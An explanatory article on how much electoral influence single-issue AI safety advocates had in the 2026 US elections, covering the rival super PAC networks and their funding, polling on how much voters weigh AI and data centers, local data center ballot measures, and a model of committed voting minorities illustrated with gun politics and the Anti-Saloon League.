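# How much electoral influence can single-issue AI safety advocates have?

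## How a single-issue group can influence policy through elections

A single-issue group supports or opposes candidates based solely on their position on one issue. American examples include the Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol in the early twentieth century, and the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun control. AI safety advocates are groups and donors whose main political aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that escape their operators' control. They tried the single-issue approach on a large scale in the 2026 US elections, spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional candidates. They were opposed by a network funded by AI investors, which wanted lighter rules.

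Other groups also campaign against AI companies, but over jobs, electricity bills or the construction of data centers. They sometimes back the same candidates as AI safety groups, and journalists often add the two groups' spending together, so totals for "AI safety" spending tend to be too high.

### Electoral leverage

Electoral leverage is the change in policy that a group causes through elections. Part of it comes from changing who holds office, which is the selection effect. The rest is the deterrence effect: officeholders change their conduct because they want to avoid the group's opposition or win its support. As a sum:

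**L = Σ (Δp × V) + Σ B**

The first sum runs over every race the group enters. Δp is how much the group's work changes its preferred candidate's chance of winning. V is the policy value of the seat, meaning the difference between what that candidate and the rival would do in office. The second sum runs over everyone else in office, and B is how much each person's behavior changes because they fear the group or hope for its help. Both sums must use the same unit, such as votes for a given bill.

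As a hypothetical example, suppose a group enters ten House races and raises its candidate's chance of winning by four percentage points in each. In every race, one candidate would vote for an AI safety bill and the other against. The selection effect is 10 × 0.04 × 1, or 0.4 of a vote. If the campaign also leads one in a hundred of the other 425 members to switch to supporting the bill, the deterrence effect is about four votes, roughly ten times as much. If no other members switch, the group gains only 0.4 of a vote. Most of the disagreement about single-issue politics is about the size of B, which is also the hardest term to observe.

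Δp is a counterfactual, so a group's win record is a poor guide to it. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, contrasted the results of two networks in the Texas and North Carolina primaries of March 2026. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans endorsed by Donald Trump. Both won more than half the vote, which in Texas avoids a run-off, so the money probably didn't change who won. Public First, the main network on the safety side, backed three Texans who all went to run-offs, and spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won narrowly. Its record that week was less impressive, but its spending was more likely to have affected a result.

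V can be small or unknown. Two Texas candidates backed by Public First, Colin Allred and Alexandra Mealer, had little public record on AI. The network told Transformer that they held strong views in private, but a group that backs such a candidate is guessing at V. V may also have been small in the most expensive AI race of the year, the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and also campaigned on AI safety, so in votes alone, the choice between them was worth almost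 nothing to either network. Bores might still have written bills and persuaded colleagues, which counts toward V, but Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, doubted that one junior member would matter much to the eventual law.

White explained the spending as deterrence. In WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a story from the public broadcaster NPR, White argued that whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates. The same explanation fits the Texas spending, because a string of easy wins shows undecided politicians that the network has money and will use it.

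For a threat to work, a politician has to know what the group wants, believe that the group can do damage, and expect to be left alone after complying. The progressive group Guardrails Action met the first condition in October 2026. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group sent a letter warning politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. A group can also influence politicians by countering somebody else's threat. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to candidates of both parties, said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that the motive was to prevent a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had shaped the positions of most candidates. Such donations succeed if politicians keep saying what they already think.

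B can also be negative. In September 2026, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money, which suggests that its support had become a liability in at least one party.

### Primaries, general elections and the rules on money

In a US primary, a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. Turnout is usually low, and party labels don't help voters choose because all the candidates on the ballot share one. Where a district reliably votes for one party, the primary in effect picks the member of Congress, as it did in New York's 12th. General elections are open to influence mainly in competitive races, meaning those that independent raters do not call safe or likely for one side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that the two big AI networks had put $50.7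 million into primaries by late October 2026.

In a general election, V also includes the effect on which party controls the chamber, which is mostly absent in a primary. When Guardrails Alliance, a group that opposes AI-industry money, targeted Democrats as well as Republicans, some Democrats objected because they feared it would help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties. This is one reason Leading the Future and Public First each run separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

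Nearly all the money goes through three kinds of organization. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, gives directly to candidates, and federal law caps what each person can contribute to it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, set one up in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) gives the limit as $5,000 per employee per year. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on its own advertisements, mailers and texts, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. It may still ask candidates where they stand. The line between permitted contact and illegal coordination can be unclear. Dream NYC, a super PAC that backed Bores, had close enough ties to his campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination.

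The third vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named for a section of the tax code. It may do some political work without naming its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the people who funded the nonprofit stay anonymous. Critics call this "dark money". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of both super PACs and dark money to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

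### The organizations active on AI

Leading the Future started first, in August 2025. Transformer credits the idea at least partly to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised $50 million, paid half, and withdrew the rest after protests inside the company, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans' donations were personal. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that would override state AI laws. It spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against state rules.

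Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built a large fund in 2024 and used it to punish opponents and support allies in both parties. The two groups share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's publication, which tracks campaign finance filings.

Public First launched some months later, explicitly to counter Leading the Future. Its co-founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah. The network centers on a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, and includes three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First. It wants developers of the strongest models to disclose more about risk, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something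 stronger. The nonprofit also does work that names no candidate. In July 2026, it announced a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Two further groups attack candidates who have AI-industry backing. Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, both Democratic operatives, launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with about $5 million from tech workers, unions and parents, and a target of $15 million (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together, which opposed six Republicans in the general election. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the field, classes both groups as "AI Populists", separate from the AI safety camp, because they object more to who controls AI than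 to the technology. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money politically toxic. It shares some demands and donors with AI safety advocates, but a candidate could satisfy it on industry money and still do little about catastrophic risk.

The amounts raised are hard to determine because the networks announce totals that include their nonprofits, and may include pledges, while trackers such as Citation Needed count only what the super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission. The networks' own totals come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) for Leading the Future and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* for its rival.

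| Network | Raised | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $140 million | Network and affiliates, own total, April 2026 | Axios |
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | Three super PACs, filings to July 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Public First | over $80 million | Own total, before Anthropic's second gift | Axios |
| Public First | $9.2 million | Three super PACs, filings to July 2026 | Citation Needed |
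| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million | Super PAC and nonprofit, October 2026 | Curi |

The $9.2 million in reported receipts cannot be complete, since the same tracker shows those PACs spending $20.8 million. Committees report large expenditures within days and receipts much later, which probably explains most of the gap. Spending is the more reliable measure. By Gage's count, the industry side had spent $27.9 million by November 6, 2026, compared with $44.4 million for AI safety and populist groups combined. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

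### Anthropic's money

Much of the money on the safety side comes from an AI company and the people who work there. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12 (Anthropic 2026) and added another $20 million on July 21 (Anthropic 2026). By the nonprofit's own figures, the second gift would bring its total funding to more than $100 million, with somewhat less than 40% coming from Anthropic.

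Anthropic says that neither gift may be used to support or oppose any candidate for federal, state or local office. The February announcement did not mention this condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as support for candidates. But a restriction did exist before July. Transformer's earlier article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the first $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections.

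The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of candidate advertising, but it limits the company's influence on elections less, because a nonprofit that spends one donor's money on public education has more of its other donors' money left for super PACs. Anthropic also says it wants to raise the salience of AI policy, and candidates gain more from campaigning on an issue when voters care more about it. The company's staff can give as they please. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a pro-regulation super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and the researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren have given to Public First's PACs.

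Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a supporter who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the aim was to offset the AI industry's political spending. Anthropic argues that the rules it favors would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, counts Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz in a single industry operation that gave over $180 million before the midterms. White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors" the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Citation Needed notes the suspicion that the policies Anthropic supports would help its business. That suspicion is stronger for export controls than for testing and disclosure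 rules. Testing and disclosure rules for the strongest models would apply to Anthropic and its main American rivals alike, though they might also deter newcomers. Tighter export controls on AI chips, which Anthropic also wants, would hold back its Chinese competitors, so both its commercial interest and its stated concern for safety favor them.

Transformer criticized Public First Action for secrecy. The newsletter is a fairly sympathetic critic, since its publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization. At least $5.5 million had passed through Public First Action to its super PACs from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. Leading the Future's super PAC, by contrast, disclosed its donors. The secrecy gives opponents an easy reply to a network whose first demand of AI companies is transparency, and it leaves voters unable to tell how much of the non-Anthropic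 money also comes from people with a stake in Anthropic.

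## What voters think about AI and how much it affects their vote

Advertising about AI can change an election only if people weigh AI when they choose a candidate. Most Americans do not want an AI data center near them, and many want a crackdown on AI companies. But the salience of AI, meaning the weight voters give it when they vote, was low on nearly every measure in 2026. Low salience limits electoral leverage, because a politician can safely ignore a majority whose votes do not depend on the issue.

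### Opinion

The clearest majorities in 2026 polling opposed data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Ohio has more than 200 working data centers, and in an October Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building more (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that large majorities opposed a local data center, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most self-identified Republicans were opposed too.

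Measured opposition depends heavily on the question. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* covers a July poll for Politico by Public First, a polling firm that shares its name with the super PAC network. In that poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Both figures are well below Gallup's. A neutral answer option would explain much of the difference, since people with weak views tend to choose one. All of these surveys came after a fast change in opinion, which Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes as a swing from cautious optimism to mostly negative views.

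Opposition to a nearby data center is only indirect evidence of whether voters want to regulate AI itself. A survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, is more direct. After the election, Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But "crack down" could mean higher taxes, limits on layoffs or safety tests for new models, and AI safety advocates mainly want the safety tests.

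### Salience

The best measure of salience is an open-ended question Gallup has asked Americans for decades. In its July 1–19 survey, the wording was "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Respondents have to come up with a problem themselves. AI does not have its own category in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, which runs to September 2026. The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stands at 1%, compared with 26% for government and 17% for the cost of living.

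Minor issues usually get higher numbers when voters choose from a list, because the list reminds people of things they would not have brought up, and someone without a strong view can pick whichever item sounds serious. Even so, few voters chose AI. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as their top issue from a list of 16, and 4% chose it first or second, compared with 29% and 46% for the cost of living. In an NBC News poll from October, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. In Cygnal's post-election survey, AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

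By contrast, Gage reports that 56% of voters in the November exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But CBS News and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both describe the question as one about "AI data centers". The television networks normally share an exit poll, so all three are probably reporting the same result. If so, the 56% covers voters' concern about data centers but not their views on the risks of AI models.

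The question's format also pushes the number up, because voters can rate data centers as a major issue and say the same of prices, corruption and immigration. Someone who decided a year ago to vote for the Democrat can honestly list data centers among the reasons. CBS News also reported that data centers were not the most crucial issue for voters.

| How the pollster asked | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
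| Open question, most important problem | Gallup, series to September 2026 | 1% computers and technology |
| Choice from a list of issues | Puck, June 2026 | 1% AI |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October 2026, in Reason | 3% AI data centers |
| What drove your vote | Cygnal, after the election, in Mills | 1% AI |
| Importance of this issue to your vote | NBC exit poll, November 2026, in Gage | 56% crucial or major factor |

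Low poll numbers can also mislead. A person whose electricity bill has gone up may blame a data center and still tell Gallup "the cost of living". Reason makes this argument about the NBC poll, where living costs were the most common top concern, and says that anger about data centers feeds a broader anger about prices. It also points out that 3% is a lot for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024. These are fair points, and they suggest that data centers mattered more than the 3% figure implies. They apply less to AI safety advocates' concerns, because a person worried about catastrophic risk has no obvious reason to name the cost of living instead.

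Evidence on actual votes is mixed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, from a Hart Research poll that the advocacy group Climate Power publicized. But voters can trust a party more on an issue without voting for it, and most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican. Reason also notes an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have been more likely to try the message. Neither explanation much supports the idea that data centers moved large numbers of votes.

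Advocates can have influence even when few voters rank their issue first. In Puck's list, 1% of voters put gun rights first, the same share as AI, and 2% put abortion first, yet groups working on guns and abortion have had a great deal of influence. Those groups had committed minorities who would vote on the issue whatever the majority thought. Whether AI safety advocates have such a minority depends on what the 1% who chose AI are worried about.

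### The data center ballot measures

Voters can express a view on data centers through a local ballot measure without voting against their party. On November 3, 2026, they did so in 41 contests across ten states, and the side that wanted limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the results for Ballotpedia, a reference site on US elections.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
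|---|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers entirely | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Ban most or only large ones | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for big projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
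| State opposition, non-binding | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| State support, non-binding | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Rezone land or permit data centers on it | 5 | Ohio 4, Nevada 1 | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Require review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

The industry's only win, shown in the last row, was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that measure also covered other kinds of development. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests and Illinois had seven, so the tally represents the Midwest better than the country as a whole. Nine of the measures had no legal force.

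A measure in Grove City, Ohio, now requires developers to get voters' approval for any project above set thresholds for land (50 acres), power (20 megawatts) and daily water use (500,000 gallons). Janesville, Wisconsin, set its threshold at $450 million for one former factory site. Voters also sided against data centers in six local measures earlier in the year. Monterey Park, California, banned them in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (88% in favor), according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

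These results are strong evidence of what voters think. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same Newsweek event as Cygnal's founder, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. But measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, so the 41 places are not a random sample. The votes also don't show how much the issue affects which candidate people support, because nobody had to choose between a data center ban and a preferred candidate.

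### What people are worried about

Electricity bills are the objection to data centers that comes up most often. Reason considers them voters' main objection, and Brookings lists them with water use and doubts about job creation. Trapnell adds land use and noise from cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. In Texas the complaint was often about public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an El Paso organizer who said rural voters connected school closures with the billions the state gives data centers. The state's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion.

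Jobs are a separate worry about AI itself. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, said at the Newsweek event that younger union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just beginning. Persily heard the same from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. People in Cygnal's focus groups suspected that data centers would expand surveillance, and called them "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Children's safety seems to serve partly as a starting point for broader regulation. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, said he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but wanted to go further, with a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before release.

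Voters and AI safety advocates mean different things by loss of control. Advocates use the phrase for AI systems that escape their operators. Mamo used similar words to describe voters who felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". A voter could feel powerless in this way and still think that fears of dangerous AI are hype. The two groups can therefore agree with the same slogan but want different laws.

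None of the five surveys in the first table asked people which danger from AI they had in mind, so the share who put catastrophic risk first has to be estimated. The 1% who chose AI in Puck's list is a sensible upper limit, since it could also include people worried about jobs, children, surveillance or the power of technology companies, and accounts from focus groups and campaigns are mostly about those concerns. If a quarter of that 1% had catastrophic risk in mind, which is probably generous, the share would be 0.25%, or 750 people in a House district where 300,000 vote. Rounding alone could move the estimate by half in either direction, and the estimate includes some people who rank the issue first but would never change their vote over it.

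### Can safety advocates draw on anger about data centers?

AI safety advocates have few voters of their own, so they have reason to seek allies among the much larger number who dislike data centers. This strategy had its first serious test in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would ban new data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws to make AI "safe and effective", spread its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticized the bill for leaving "safe" and "effective" undefined and gave it almost no chance of becoming law. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, still thought populism might be the only way to get concerns about existential risk heard, because technical rules with real force looked even less likely to pass.

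A reader of that article, who writes about data center politics in the journal One Thousand Means, made a fuller case for a coalition. The reader argued that most people in the movement want cheap electricity and secure jobs, and that neither demand conflicts with reducing catastrophic risk. Safety advocates are not trusted, in this view, but could earn trust by supporting environmental demands that matter little to them. People believe Sanders when he talks about extinction because nobody suspects him of promoting the technology industry. The reader also thought Anthropic's money was ruining the alliance, since progressives resented spending against candidates they liked. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, saw the November results as proof that people were angry and united against data centers, AI and technology billionaires.

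The opposing argument is that environmental and labor groups would prevail whenever the coalition had to choose. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer quoted in Transformer, observes that these groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks". Signs of this had already appeared in the spring. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when introducing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity costs. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

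The Texas results show the kind of candidate such a coalition might elect. James Talarico, now senator-elect, called for an end to the sales tax exemption for data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor, wanted a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. An AI company could meet most demands like these by paying its own power and tax bills, and keep training the same models. If one county bans data centers, a developer can build in the next, and Mamo noted that some parts of the country want the investment. A ban would slow AI development only if it covered enough places to make computing power scarce, and even a national ban could push development abroad.

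Safety advocates who adopt the data center cause would also make bipartisan votes harder to win, because data centers are the one part of AI policy that already divides Congress by party. Newsweek scored every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican and Democratic voters are closer on data centers than their representatives are, so the split in Congress could narrow, but the views of the members who would vote on a bill in 2027 matter first.

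People who distrust AI companies and people who fear catastrophe have the strongest case for working together when they want legislators to vote the same way. The best example is a federal law that overrides state AI rules, which both groups have good reason to oppose. The case is much weaker for choosing candidates, because a candidate's promise to stop a data center is very weak evidence of what they would do about catastrophic risk, the part of V that matters to safety advocates.

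## How a small group of committed voters can outweigh a majority

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate voted on an amendment to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Polls put public support at about 90%, but the amendment failed. President Obama pointed out that its supporters outnumbered its opponents, but that the opponents "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time".

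*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) turns that explanation into a model and tests it on decades of Senate votes. The model predicts when an officeholder will side with a small group that cares intensely about an issue over a much larger group that hardly cares. This is relevant to AI safety advocates because their issue polls about as low as gun rights.

### The model

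The model has one incumbent, who wants to win re-election but also has views on policy, or a party that has them. Most voters choose on big issues such as public spending. On a secondary issue such as gun control, a minority wants one thing and cares a great deal, while the majority wants the opposite and cares little. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *Guns and Votes*, an earlier paper on guns alone, set out the mathematics in full. Each group's pull on the incumbent is the product of four numbers:

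**pull = n × α × χ × φ**

Here n is the group's share of the electorate, and α is how much its members care about the issue compared with the rest of politics. χ is the chance that a member knows how the incumbent voted. φ reflects how many members are close enough to undecided that one issue could change their vote, so a group of loyal partisans has a low φ even if they feel strongly about the issue. Suppose the minority is a tenth the size of the majority, but its members care five times as much and are twice as likely to know how the incumbent voted. If φ is the same for both groups, they have equal influence, and with any further advantage to the minority, the incumbent gains votes by siding with it.

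Let G be the resulting gain in the incumbent's chance of re-election, and let C be the smallest such gain that would make up for voting against their own view. An incumbent with a single vote to cast sides with the minority if G is at least as large as C.

In the full model, a senator votes twice, once early in the term and once late. Voters give more weight to recent votes, so the early vote has only a fraction of the late one's effect, say half. Suppose a senator considers voting against conscience as bad as losing three percentage points of re-election chance. If G is two points, the senator never sides with the minority. If G is four, the senator follows conscience on the early vote, which is worth only two points, but sides with the minority on the late vote, which is worth the full four. If G is eight, even the early vote is worth four points, so the senator sides with the minority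 both times.

So the model predicts a switch before an election only when three conditions hold. The seat must be at risk, since an incumbent who is retiring or sure to win has nothing to gain. There must be no equally strong minority on the other side, because the two would cancel out and leave G near zero. The minority must also be of intermediate size, because one that is too small gets nothing, and a very large one gets the incumbent's vote from the first day. Influence keeps growing with size, even when the minority is so large that there is no switch to observe.

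The number of votes involved can be small. In another invented example, 4% of a state's voters care intensely about an issue, and half of them would desert an incumbent who voted against them on it. Another 60% hold the opposite view, but only 1% of those would desert over it. Voting against the minority would lose the incumbent 2.0 points and voting against the majority would lose 0.6, so the incumbent does better to side with the minority. If the deserters vote for the opponent instead of staying home, the effect on the margin doubles, to 4.0 points and 1.2. At these rates of desertion, a minority of 1.2% would break even with a majority fifty times its size. But if 4% of the majority would desert instead of 1%, voting against them would lose 2.4 points, and the incumbent would do better to side with the majority.

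### How senators vote as elections approach

US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years. Researchers can therefore compare how senators close to an election and senators years away from one vote on the same bill, and can also follow one senator through several terms. Bouton and colleagues studied votes from lists kept by Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee. They used party as a stand-in for a senator's own views.

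On guns, they expected Democrats to move toward the gun-rights side near an election, because gun-rights voters are far better organized than supporters of gun control. On the environment, they expected Republicans to move toward regulation, because there is a committed minority of pro-environment voters but no equivalent on the other side, where voters tend to oppose taxes and regulation in general. On reproductive rights, mainly abortion, both sides have committed voters, so they expected neither party to move.

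| Issue | Votes cast by senators | Who moved in the last two years of a term | Compared with other senators | Same senator over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1,460 (1994–2012) | Democrats, toward gun rights | 7.0 to 8.5 points | about 10 points |
| Environment | 37,277 (1971–2012) | Republicans, toward regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Reproductive rights | 4,995 (1997–2012) | Nobody | No significant change | No significant change |

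Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cast 11 votes on gun bills in these years. He took the pro-gun side once, in 2008, which was the only one of those votes that fell in the last two years of a term. Republicans did not change their votes on guns significantly as elections approached, and neither did Democrats on the environment. Their own views already matched the committed minority's.

The environmental effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker when each senator's votes are compared only with their own votes at other times. In that comparison, a difference that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if elections had no effect. The gun effect is several times larger, and gun-lobby money doesn't account for it. Senators who received more of that money voted pro-gun more often, but in an earlier paper Bouton and colleagues still found the shift before elections after controlling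 for contributions.

Retiring senators and senators with safe seats serve as a check on whether re-election pressure explains the shifts. Democrats seeking re-election became 8 to 12 points more likely to vote pro-gun near the end of a term, and retiring Democrats did not. But few senators retired, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Democrats with safe seats, which the economists define as a last victory margin in the top tenth, shifted by no more than about four points, too little to distinguish from zero. The result for safe Republicans on the environment is less convincing because their shift, between 0.1 and 1.6 points, was close to that of Republicans with ordinary seats.

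The economists measured the size of the minority by subscriptions to gun magazines and membership in Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club. Democrats' shift on guns was clearest in states with a moderate number of subscriptions, as the model predicts.

These effects change few votes in the Senate. When the parties are evenly matched, about 16 Democratic senators are in the last two years of a term. A shift of 7 to 10 percentage points among them adds one to two pro-gun votes to a roll call. The Republican shift on the environment adds at most a third of a vote. The 2013 background-check amendment fell six votes short of the 60 it needed, so nervousness about the next election can explain only part of its defeat.

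In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Bouton and colleagues wrote that their estimates would have predicted 93 of 99 senators' votes on that amendment. Party alone would have predicted 91, since only eight senators broke with their party, leaving aside the majority leader, who voted no for procedural reasons. The 90% figure overstates how one-sided opinion was. In a January 2013 Pew Research Center poll, 51% said it was more important to control gun ownership and 45% said it was more important to protect gun rights.

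The test captures only the part of a minority's influence that changes as elections approach. It misses Democrats from states with high gun ownership who vote pro-gun all term, and candidates who never get nominated because of their views on guns. This matters especially for the abortion result. Republicans and Democrats in the sample were 72 points apart on reproductive rights, compared with 42 on guns and 38 on the environment. Committed voters on abortion may well have helped produce that gap through a selection effect, by shaping whom each party nominates. Senators' votes on abortion did not shift before elections, which shows only that these voters had no additional deterrent effect on sitting senators.

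### The Anti-Saloon League

Gun-rights voters mostly support one party, but the Anti-Saloon League, which Ohio temperance campaigners founded in 1893, got its leverage by moving votes between the parties. It told supporters in both parties to back whichever candidate would vote for restrictions on alcohol, whatever else that candidate stood for. A legislator who drank, or who privately thought Prohibition foolish, could still get the League's support by voting for those restrictions.

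The method had its first great success in the 1905 race for governor of Ohio, which Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence* describes. The Republican governor, Myron Herrick, had forced the rewriting of a bill allowing communities to vote themselves dry by threatening to veto it. The League looked for a Republican to challenge Herrick for the nomination, found none, and backed the Democrat, John Pattison. Pattison won by a substantial margin, while Republicans took every other state office.

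That split is strong evidence that some voters crossed party lines for one candidate. It doesn't show how many did so over alcohol, since Herrick also had the support of George Cox, the unpopular Republican boss of Cincinnati. But the League could gain influence over politicians elsewhere as long as they believed it had defeated him. They also learned that it would punish politicians for weakening a bill, not just for killing one.

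The League reached voters through existing churches, which gave it a weekly audience and a source of small donations. The number of churches working with it more than doubled between 1905 and 1915. In the model's terms, the churches raised χ, the chance that a sympathetic voter knew how the incumbent had voted. The League's opponents were also slow to unite, because brewers expected any ban to spare beer and mostly left the distillers to fight alone.

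National politics also helped the League. Ley and Clayton argue in *Constitutional Choices* that the threat from single-issue groups was unusually strong between 1880 and 1920 because elections were unstable and both parties were split over alcohol. Neither party endorsed the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, but House Democrats voted for it 141 to 64 and House Republicans 137 to 62. Today's parties are also closely matched, but far fewer voters move between them, which lowers φ for any group that hopes to copy the League.

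Prohibition also offers a test of what happens when a committed minority on the other side disappears. German-Americans had a large German-language press and thousands of clubs, many of which met over beer. They were among the best-organized opponents of Prohibition until 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and officials and neighbors turned on German institutions. *Policy Consequences of Civil Society* (Resch and Schneer 2022) compares House votes on two nearly identical amendments, before and after the crackdown. The House voted 197 to 190 for the first in 1914, well short of the two-thirds it needed, and 282 to 128 for the second in 1917.

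Resch and Schneer estimate that the suppression of German-American groups switched between 11 and 30 votes. Even 11 would have decided the outcome, since the amendment cleared the two-thirds mark by only about eight. The switches were most common in districts with moderate to high German-American populations, where a representative could plausibly have gone either way. The exact number is uncertain because the war also changed how Americans saw alcohol in other ways, and comparing districts removes only the changes that affected all of them equally. The pattern still fits the model well, since the League won when the committed minority opposing it was suppressed.

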